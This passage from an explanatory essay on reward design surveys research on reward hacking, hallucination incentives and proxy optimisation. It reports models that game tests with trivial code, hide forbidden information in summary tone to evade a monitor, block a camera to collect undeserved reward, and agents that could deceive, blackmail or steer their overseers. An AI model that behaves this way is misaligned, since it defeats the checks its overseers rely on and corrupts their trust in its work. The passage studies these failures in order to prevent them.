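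Using several rewards also works. The designer could count left turns and right turns separately and judge each trip by the larger of the two totals. Consistent trips then score 2 and inconsistent ones score 1. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues for this approach in general. *Reward is Enough*, co-written by Richard Sutton, had claimed that a single number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* replies that some compromises are not optimal under any set of weights.

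Suppose a robot can score 10 for speed and 0 for safety, 0 for speed and 10 for safety, or 4 for each. Whatever the weights, one of the extremes has a higher weighted sum than the compromise. But tossing a coin between the extremes gives an average of 5 for each, which also beats the compromise. If only long-run averages matter, nothing is lost by never choosing the compromise. It is a problem when every trip must be reasonably safe, because the coin toss makes some trips score 0 for safety.

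A designer can still combine requirements like these into a single number, but this can make the reward harder to find. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley consider a task in which the agent should do as well as possible on one objective while reaching a threshold on another. The agent may pass the threshold and later fall below it, so the designer can compute the reward only at the end, and the agent gets zero at every earlier step. They prefer to give the agent the separate rewards and a rule for combining them. This needs more computation, but the agent can adapt faster when the rule changes. Neither separate rewards nor a richer state helps if the robot never reaches the roof.

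### No credit for "I don't know"

Language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, which is called hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that grading helps this behavior persist. Most tests of language models give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so they don't distinguish admitting uncertainty from making a mistake.

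If a model's answer is right with probability p, guessing has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. A random guess at a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 times, which on a right/wrong test still gives a higher expected score than honestly admitting to not knowing. Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

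"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer with factual errors. Benchmark scores are not training rewards, but developers use them to choose data, methods and models. A grader that marks answers only right or wrong during training creates the same incentive to guess rather than admit ignorance.

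The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise mistakes. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)L,

which is above zero exactly when p > L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the designer sets L / (1 + L) = t, which gives

L = t / (1 − t).

The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2 for t = 0.75.) A model that is 80 percent sure should answer when t is 0.75, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. It should abstain when t is 0.9, because answering would score −1 on average. A test can create the same incentive without penalties by giving t points for "I don't know", 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

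Some human exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that established benchmarks should adopt these penalties and state the confidence threshold in their instructions. One model can then do best under every penalty. Otherwise, a cautious model and a bold one will each do best under different penalties, and people will argue over which penalty is fair.

A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), shows how much the grading matters. On 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 percent correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0 percent, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8 percent of the questions and GPT-5-mini on 20.8 percent, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of them. With a one-point penalty per mistake, their scores would be about −56 and −5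 per hundred questions. When both models were instructed never to abstain, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate as well.

The same paper tested a simple safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This reduced errors but lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would reject it. When the instructions stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised all four models' scores.

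### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

A better scoring rule changes which behaviour scores best, but a model may not adopt that behaviour. The four models in the *Nature* paper abstained more as the threshold rose. But without the safeguard, all of them still answered too often at penalties of 3 and 9, and would have scored higher by never answering.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found even less response to penalties. They told a range of models about penalties of up to 100 for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is 99 percent sure, yet the models almost never abstained, even on very hard questions. But they often had useful information about their own uncertainty. When the researchers applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence, every model's score on the hardest test improved.

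*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions twice, the second time with the option of not answering, and found evidence that their confidence helped determine when they abstained. But a model can use its confidence this way and still ignore the threshold in its instructions.

The wording of the instructions can affect how often a model abstains far more than the threshold does. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to give only its answer or the words "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, though the rate had little room to rise. Without the line, the rate had plenty of room to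 rise but fell as the threshold went up. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is following the rule. These results may not carry over to the largest models.

An early attempt to train on the rule failed because group-relative training removed most of the reward's dependence on the threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, point out that dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the penalty. With 4 right answers and 12 wrong ones, for example, the normalized rewards are +1.73 and −0.58 whether the penalty for a mistake is 0, 1 or 9. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and those were rare.

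He and colleagues subtract the average but skip the division. Since the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1, they also gradually scale down the rewards at high thresholds, which doesn't change when answering is worthwhile. As the stated target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19 to 49 percent, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent. The model clearly responded to the target, but its accuracy was still below 90 percent at the highest setting.

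Part of the remaining gap may exist because models don't know their chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) observes that the rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure this knowledge. The *Nature* paper concedes three objections to the rule itself: users rarely state a threshold, some mistakes do much more harm than others, and a good answer is often a hedge rather than a flat assertion or "I don't know".

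### What happens to an objective that earns nothing

Training gives an agent no reason to acquire an objective that earns no reward, but an agent that already has the objective may keep it. Designers who leave an objective unrewarded on purpose have to account for this. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) shows that in GRPO, when all the attempts in a group score the same, the update contains only the pull towards the reference policy. That pull tends to preserve whatever the model did before.

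Whether the objective lasts depends largely on how much reward the model loses by pursuing it. Suppose a model already tends to say "I don't know", and a right/wrong grader scores eight attempts at a question. If the model abstains all eight times, every attempt gets the same score, so the scores don't discourage abstaining. If it abstains seven times and makes one lucky guess, the guess gets +2.65 and each abstention gets −0.38, so training makes guessing more likely and honest abstention less likely. The same weights produce the model's answers to other questions, so it may abstain less on those too, including questions where no guess would have succeeded.

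## Can designers make an unwanted aim earn nothing?

Designers can try to arrange the reward and the environment so that pursuing an unwanted aim, such as gaining influence outside the task or altering the agent's own score, makes no difference to the agent's return. This is an alternative to penalties, which work only on acts that somebody detects. A lack of reward is a problem, however, when it applies to behavior the designer wants, such as careful delivery.

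### Tracing the path from action to reward

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a test for this that needs only a diagram of what affects what. Their example is a program that recommends a series of posts to a user and earns reward for clicks. Its designers want posts that match the user's interests, but they don't want the program to change the user's opinions to make clicks easier to get. The main arrows in the diagram are:

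- posts → clicks
- posts → the user's later opinions → clicks
- the user's original opinions → the user's later opinions

Roughly, an agent has an incentive to control a variable if its action can change its expected reward through that variable. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is possible only if a chain of arrows runs from the action through the variable to the reward. Without such a chain, either the agent can't change the variable or changing it doesn't affect the reward. The user's later opinions lie on such a chain. The original opinions also affect clicks, but no arrow leads from the posts to them.

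A complete chain means that some set of numbers consistent with the diagram would create an incentive, not that the actual numbers do. The test is therefore better at ruling incentives out than at confirming them.

To break the chain, the designers can reward the program for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. They train a separate model to predict what the user would click on with his or her original opinions. The program still has a reason to choose interesting posts, but the user's later opinions no longer affect its reward.

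Suppose the program shows two posts. If the first is calm, the user clicks on each with probability 0.5, for an expected total of 1.0 clicks. If the first is inflammatory, the user clicks on it with probability only 0.4, but becomes agitated and clicks on the second with probability 0.8, for a total of 1.2. A program rewarded for actual clicks therefore earns more by inflaming the user. If it is rewarded for predicted clicks instead, the second post still counts for 0.5, so starting with the inflammatory post earns 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, less than the 1.0 from starting with the calm one.

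But if the original user would click on the inflammatory post with probability 0.6, the program should show it under either reward, and the user still ends up agitated. Removing the path removes the incentive to change opinions, but opinions may still change as a side effect, which the definition excludes by design.

The predictor also has to be right about the original user. If its training data come from people who had already read a string of inflammatory posts, its predictions include the effect of those posts, and the problem returns. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get if offered on its own. They also concede that the test can't compare the strength of two incentives. It needs a correct diagram too, though they reply that many of the arrows follow from the designers' own choices. That reply is fair for arrows that represent the formula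 for the reward, but less so for arrows that represent what a person might do after reading the agent's output.

### The sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, try to deal with the person as well. They worry that a very capable agent could maximise its reward by taking control of whatever supplies it, and of anyone who might interfere. They put the agent on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. An episode runs as follows:

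1. The door locks and the operator starts the episode.
2. At each step the agent prints some text on a screen. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.
3. The episode ends after a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button to leave early, every remaining step gets a reward of 0 before the door opens.
4. The operator leaves, and no new episode begins until an operator comes back and starts one.

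The agent chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode only. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't act there until the door opens, and by then all the rewards for the episode are fixed. The agent therefore can't increase the reward it is maximising by influencing the outside world.

The design needs both the room and the short horizon. An agent confined to the room but concerned with later episodes could persuade the operator to do something outside that raised its future rewards. If the agent had a short horizon but no room, it could interfere with the outside world during the episode.

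Cohen and colleagues point out two gaps in this argument. First, the agent has to learn how the world works, and may wrongly believe that outside events can help it. Second, the reward exists in two places, as the number the operator typed and as the contents of a memory cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, the two have always matched, so the agent can't tell from experience which one counts. An agent that believes the cell counts might try to trick the operator into having someone change it later.

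Their remedy is to make the agent favour world models that need little memory to work out what happens during an episode. Each memory cell a model needs multiplies its initial weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, a model that needs three more cells than another starts with a thousandth of its weight, other things being equal. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to keep track of the outside world as well as the room, so it should need more memory. If every sufficiently accurate model of that kind does need more memory, the probability that the agent eventually stops using such models approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

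The evidence for this assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues found that memory use rose with environment size among agents with above-median scores on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard. This finding is much narrower than the assumption, which covers every accurate model of a room and the world around it.

The agent is also impossible to build. The proof that it eventually earns at least as much as a human mentor assumes that the true environment is among the models the agent considers, which in effect means simulating the whole world. Cohen and colleagues reply that solving a problem in theory often helps people solve it in practice later. The safety result, too, holds only in the limit. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, still has only informal arguments for the period before that. The main one is that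 the agent should learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there.

The agent might deceive the operator, since it earns reward for convincing answers whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues accept this, but argue that the failure isn't dangerous and that people can work on it by trial and error. For example, operators could use another episode to ask for the best argument against a proposal. They take blackmail more seriously. The agent might threaten to cause harm in the outside world unless it gets a high reward. They answer that it can act there only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing there. This seems right, but an operator who does nothing also gets no use out of that episode's work.

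### Forecasts instead of outcomes

The operator in the sealed room has to reward a plan before anyone has tried it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply a similar restriction to every step of a task, and they tested it on real language models. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the reward for that step plus all later rewards. MONA adjusts it to increase only

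rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later on. The forecast must not depend on what actually happens afterwards.

The parcel robot shows why the second term is needed. If the scanner reads each parcel only once, a robot that looks one step ahead would scan four parcels and then have no reason to start carrying any of them, because the first three steps of a delivery earn nothing. An overseer can give it a reason by approving of each step towards the address. If the scanner reads parcels repeatedly, every extra scan earns 1 immediately, so approval for a carrying step must exceed approval for another scan by more than 1.

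MONA targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to obtain an undeserved reward. Under MONA, the reward used to train each action does not depend on the states and rewards that follow it, so the agent has no incentive to set up a trick that produces reward later. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of the present step.

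The first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was cheating. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. In ten runs of each method, MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" because it was already too good at such problems to improve. Without that instruction, ordinary training still led to cheating, while the model learned nothing new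 with MONA.

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that the rewarded decision always matched nationality, but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70 percent of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Ordinary training produced a model that scored above this by conveying nationality through the tone of the summary, although a monitor found almost no mention of it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

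Farquhar and colleagues warn that training against a monitor can teach a model to evade it, and this result looks like an example. But in one run they accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality, and it still hid nationality in the tone. The model probably tended not to mention nationality in the first place. The experiment is better evidence that ordinary training can produce hidden messages than that the monitor caused them.

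The third experiment was a small grid in which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. Each box added 1 to the reward, each step subtracted 0.01, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent could block the camera with one box, then push in both and earn almost 2. A MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. The agent blocked the camera more often as the researchers let it plan further ahead. Because a method can look safe when the agent has just never discovered the trick, they also started MONA from a policy that always cheated, and training removed the cheating.

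The way the overseer makes the forecast was critical. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the forecast with the actual result when a frozen copy of the model made the decision. The model quickly learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy, and nationality affected the decisions again.

An agent rewarded according to its overseer's forecasts can't learn a good strategy that the overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in a 2016 game by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which experts at first took for a blunder. In theory, if approval equals the true value of the next state under the best policy, MONA finds an optimal policy, and if it equals the value under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. But someone has to produce those values. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* repeated the grid experiment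 with overseers that had to learn what to approve of. In its small-scale trials, the best calibrated overseer led to the intended behaviour only 11.9 percent of the time, against 99.9 percent with perfect approval. It also led to no observed cheating, but this is weak evidence of safety because the agent rarely completed the task.

MONA also doesn't prevent single-step tricks. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can usually spot such tricks more easily than longer ones, and that designers should make the steps small enough to judge. They admit that they can't prove MONA rules out longer tricks, since an agent may complete the first part by accident and then find that the second part earns reward immediately. They think this is much less likely than finding a trick by planning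 for it.

In 2020, Richard Ngo raised a different objection to short-sighted training: a model might still learn to plan for the long term in its own reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA removes only the incentive that training provides. In early 2025, they advised developers to rely on better monitoring and hold off on using MONA until agents became harder to supervise.

### Learning a reward without steering it

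An agent that learns its reward function from people while it is acting may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. The child can expect a reward of 10 if the goal is to become a banker, but only 1 if it is to become a doctor, because that is harder. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who maximises expected reward therefore asks the mother, and so chooses the goal that the parents were supposed to teach.

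Now suppose that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1, whichever goal is right. The child still asks her, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. But asking the mother is worse than asking the father under either goal.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines the right reward function, and the agent's experience only gives it evidence about which environment it is in. Formally, for a reward function R, a history h of actions and observations, and possible environments μ,

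P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over all environments. The first factor doesn't depend on anything the agent does. If the parents always agree, for example, the child's learning is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact.

An agent can still gain by influencing its goal even if it can't make one goal more likely than another. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can press a button that swaps the goals but not the sides, so that it wants its opponent to win. Pressing leaves the chance that its goal is a win for white at one half, but the agent gains because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process unriggable but still influenceable.

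One proposed remedy is to tie the goal to what would have happened without the agent's interference. Suppose the agent's goal is whatever reward function someone writes on a piece of paper in an hour's time. The agent can then set its own goal by writing on the paper. If its goal is instead what the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, writing on the paper doesn't change the goal.

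An experiment tested this on a small grid with money at one end and a stethoscope at the other, where each move reduced the reward by 0.1. The corrected agent treated the mother's answer as right. In one version, both agents knew that either parent would say "doctor". The ordinary agent went straight for the money without asking, because without an answer it could count the money at half value. It expected a reward of 4.9 but got −0.1 under the correct reward function. The corrected agent fetched the stethoscope and got 0.9.

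On the grid, it is easy to define what the mother would have said. With a real agent, nobody can observe what people would have wanted if they had never switched the agent on. The agent has to estimate this, and nobody can check the estimate directly. The remedy also makes the agent harder to correct. Armstrong and colleagues say that if people can modify the learning process while the agent runs, the agent can almost certainly manipulate it. Designers would therefore have to decide before the agent runs what counts as asking and what counts as a parent.

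### When the reward signal may be wrong

The sealed room relies on the operator's scores, MONA on the overseer's forecasts and the corrected child on the mother's answer. Any of these can be wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, add this possibility to the Markov decision process. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s), but the agent sees only

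R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s)),

where Cₛ is a rule that may distort the reward differently in each state. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then always shows the maximum reward of 1.

Suppose the robot has 100 steps to divide between the shower and the kitchen, and its sensor shows a reward of 1 per step in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. If the sensor is right, spending k steps in the shower earns a true reward of k. If the sensor swaps the two rooms' rewards, the true reward is 100 − k. The robot sees the same numbers in both cases, so it acts the same way. A robot that knew the true rewards would earn 100 in either case. Whatever k is, the robot that relies on the sensor falls short of this by at least 50 in one of the two cases, and by at most 100.

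The general theorem, which Everitt and colleagues call a no-free-lunch theorem, uses the same trick. Every possible world has a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the distortion changes to match, so the agent sees the same thing in both. If designers assume nothing about where the signal is wrong, no agent can be guaranteed to do well, because the worst-case shortfall of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

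Everitt and colleagues show that some natural assumptions don't help much. Even if the environment has no traps, most states have a fairly high true reward, and at most a few have a distorted observed reward, an agent that maximises the observed reward can do almost as badly as possible. So can an agent that tries to maximise the true reward and treats the observed one only as evidence. With 100 states that might be distorted, either agent can lose 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. This happens because the agent learns about a state's reward only while in that state, so it never gets evidence against a faulty reading.

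Learning about a state while in other states can solve this problem. A person might describe the shower while the robot is in the kitchen, or the robot might learn from stories or from watching people. If at most q states distort what the agent observes, it can learn the true reward of every state as long as it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. With one faulty state, observations from three different states are enough, because at least two of them must be correct.

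This assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives the information. A short-circuit in the shower is an error of this kind. But a supervisor who always overrates confident answers makes the same mistake wherever the agent is, so the majority vote will be wrong too.

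## Is any proxy safe to pursue without limit?

Nearly every grader has errors that carry over into the proxy, as when a supervisor always overrates confident answers. If the agent can choose from all policies, only a proxy that ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or ranks them all equal, can guarantee that no gain in proxy reward will come with a loss of true reward. A proxy whose best policy is a good one is much easier to find, but whether a given proxy meets this lower standard depends on the environment.

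### Hackable pairs

In 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two reward functions. Switching from π to π′ then raises one return and lowers the other. If no two policies are like this, the reward functions are unhackable.

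"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. If she rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is [1, 1, 0]. This proxy is safe because the robot can earn more only by cleaning at least one more of those two rooms, and the most it can neglect is the kitchen, so the number of clean rooms can't fall. A proxy of [1, 0, 0] isn't safe because the robot earns 1 for cleaning only the attic and nothing for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

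She can also safely ignore some differences between rooms. If the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are [1, 1.5, 2], a proxy of [1, 1, 1] is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, even though the two are worth only 2.5 together.

This assumes that the robot follows a fixed list of rooms. If it can also choose rooms at random, the proxy [1, 1, 0], which looked safe, is hackable. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic with a 90% chance each day earns, on average, a lower proxy reward of 0.9 but a higher true reward of 1.9.

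Two reward functions are unhackable if no change of policy raises the return under one while lowering it under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that this is possible only if the two functions rank all policies the same way, or if at least one of them gives every policy the same return. The result holds in any environment with finitely many states and actions in which every state is reachable, provided the agent can use any policy, including randomised ones. The theorem needs no further assumption about the transition rule.

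A coin toss is enough to see why. Suppose two reward functions are unhackable and neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. Let the agent toss a biased coin at the start, and follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both returns rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum. Any other policy therefore matches this mixture at some λ under one reward function and at some λ under the other. If those values were 0.6 and 0.4, the policy would beat the mixture at λ = 0.5 under one reward function and lose to it under the other, which would make the pair hackable. So the two values must be equal for every policy, and both reward functions rank policies by that one number. (As before, an ordinary policy can replace the coin.)

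The theorem holds for any set of policies that leaves room for a small change in every direction, so it still applies if we consider only near-optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a newer proof that is easier to picture. If two returns don't increase in exactly the same direction at a policy, some small step from there raises one and lowers the other.

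A finite set of policies, such as the robot's eight fixed cleaning lists, is different because it leaves no room for small steps. Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite set and any reward function, there is a second reward function that is unhackable with respect to the first, is not constant, and does not rank the policies identically. It can be found by gradually turning the original reward function into its opposite. Two policies must tie before they can swap places in the ranking, so stopping at the first tie gives a reward function that makes some differently ranked policies equal but reverses no pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a small oversight in this result by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line, since every pair would then tie at once. The exception for finite sets covers the deterministic policies of a finite environment,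 but it is of little use for language models because training adjusts the probabilities of their words continuously.

But the best policy under a hackable proxy can still be excellent. Suppose the parcel robot whose scanner reads each parcel once gets a proxy reward of 1 per scan and 2 per delivery, while the true reward is 1 per delivery. Scanning four parcels and delivering none earns a proxy reward of 4, while scanning and delivering a single parcel earns 3. The first policy earns more proxy reward but less true reward, so the pair is hackable. Yet scanning and delivering every parcel earns the most under both rewards, so a robot that maximises this proxy does what the designer wants, although it might do worse for a while before it reaches that policy.

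Skalse and colleagues call their own definition of hackability "arguably too strict", mainly because it treats behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward the same as the reverse. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable because it gives no credit for solving climate change, but the robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues worry more about simple behaviour of this kind. An agent may learn it early in training, leading the designer to trust the proxy, and then abandon it later.

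The same problem arises when the reward is right but the agent plans with a faulty model of its environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that if the model and the real environment don't rank all policies identically, and neither makes every policy equally good, then some change of policy is an improvement in the model but a mistake in reality. The paper also calculates how big such mistakes can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and, for any action, the model assigns at most 0.1 percent of the probability to the wrong outcomes. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the highest possible return is 10, and no policy can be better than another by more than about 0.09 in the model and also worse by more than about 0.09 in reality. With γ = 0.99, the highest return is 100 and the limit rises to about 9, so a horizon ten times longer makes the possible error about a hundred times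 larger. Such mistakes may hardly matter for an agent that looks only a few steps ahead.

### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines where an agent ends up if it pursues a proxy indefinitely, whereas hackability concerns any two policies. In the paper's model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, and people want more of each. The attributes draw on a shared resource, so they can't all be high at once, and each has a minimum value. The proxy leaves out at least one attribute. A robot changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the resource allows.

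"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. An even split puts each attribute at 5, which gives the highest possible total, 20. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement. If no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with revenue and engagement at √50 each, or about 7.1, and diversity and well-being at zero, for a total of about 14.1.

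The decline may not show at first. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each and the other two attributes at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. As the system shifts resources towards the rewarded attributes, the proxy rises throughout, but the total climbs to 20 and then falls to 14.1.

If the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could increase the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resource to raise a rewarded one, so the process would not have settled.

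The main theorem also gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. The recommendation example can't show this, because a negative attribute has a positive square and so uses up budget instead of freeing it. *Against Proxy Optimization*, a 2026 philosophical critique by Neth, has an example that can. The total value is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Suppose the proxy rewards only happiness. If beauty has a floor of zero, happiness ends at 4.25, and so does the total. If the floor is −10, happiness reaches only 4.32, and the total is −5.7. Happiness can never exceed 4.33, however much beauty the robot sacrifices, so the total falls without limit as the floor is lowered.

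Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the required condition compactness. For any level of value u, the set of all states that respect the resource limit and are worth at least u, ignoring the floors, must be closed and bounded, so moving far enough in any direction must either break the budget or bring the value below u. They prove that compactness holds exactly when, for every level u, every incomplete proxy and every attribute it omits, setting that attribute's floor low enough guarantees that the world ends up worth no more than u.

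Compactness tends to hold when each further unit of an attribute adds less value for the resources it takes. It fails if trading one attribute for another stays worthwhile no matter how far the trade goes. Suppose that x + y cannot exceed 5, the total value to people is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Each unit moved from x to y adds 1 to the total value, so a robot that maximises y also maximises that value.

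Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the floors may be high enough to limit the damage. In the example with a floor of zero, a world that starts with 2 of each attribute has a total of 4 and ends at 4.25, so the faulty proxy improves it. Compactness is too strong because it rules out any value function with a lower limit. If no state can be worth less than zero, every state within the budget is worth at least zero, and that set has no lower bound, so it is not compact. Yet rescaling x + y to lie between 0 and 1 would not change which states are better than which, and the robot would do the same things with the same regrettable results.

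He proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every best attainable state, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. Maximising the proxy then never gives the best result.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every attainable state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then ends with the world worse than it was.

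Minimal Balance and Actual Balance are easier to check against a real case than compactness, and neither needs a precise scale of value. In the recommendation example, Minimal Balance holds because the best state has every attribute at 5. Actual Balance holds only if the starting total is above 17.3, the most that three attributes can provide when the fourth is at zero. If the total starts at 16, Actual Balance fails, but maximising revenue and engagement still lowers the total to 14.1. Actual Balance is therefore sufficient for harm but not necessary. As Neth points out, these results concern only the long run, so a designer can't use them to predict when the decline will begin.

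Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that designers update the proxy as they go. At each stage, the robot trades only between the attribute that matters most at the margin and the one that matters least, and holds the others constant. In the recommendation example, one round would turn a 2 and a 6.8 into two 5s, and another would do the same for the remaining pair, which gives the optimal total of 20. Neth objects that this requires the designers to measure every attribute at some point and to know how much each one matters. Designers who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He prefers the more modest rule of stopping when things seem to be getting worse and then looking for a better proxy. This rule only requires designers to tell roughly whether things are getting better or worse, but it guarantees much less.

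A proxy that rewards every attribute can still fail if it trades them off at the wrong rates. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show that maximizing such a proxy always leads to a state where no attribute can rise without another falling. They also prove that, for any state of this kind, some proxy has its maximum there. In the recommendation example, one such state has 10 units of revenue and nothing else. Less extreme errors also do harm. A proxy that values one unit of revenue as much as ten units of any other attribute ends with a total of 12.8, which is worse than the result of leaving out diversity and well-being altogether.

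### How much a proxy has to specify

A designer who knows the environment can look for low floors and bad trade-offs before the agent starts. In their 2026 paper on attainability, Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain to be safe when the designer doesn't know the environment.

Marklund and colleagues define a safety threshold by comparing two kinds of agent. The first follows a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of what people want. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is highly capable and knows the environment well, but it maximises a reward function unrelated to what people want, so it could rearrange the world in ways that nobody would choose. They assume that the second outcome is much worse than the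 first. They set the threshold, V†, between the values of the two outcomes and call anything below it catastrophic.

Let p be the highest attainability of any outcome, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The theorem says that a proxy whose pursuit reaches the threshold must contain at least

(1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

bits of information about the true reward. Here V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and the standard deviation of the true reward that results from maximising an unrelated reward function. D(a ‖ b) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)). It is roughly the information needed to raise a success rate from b to a.

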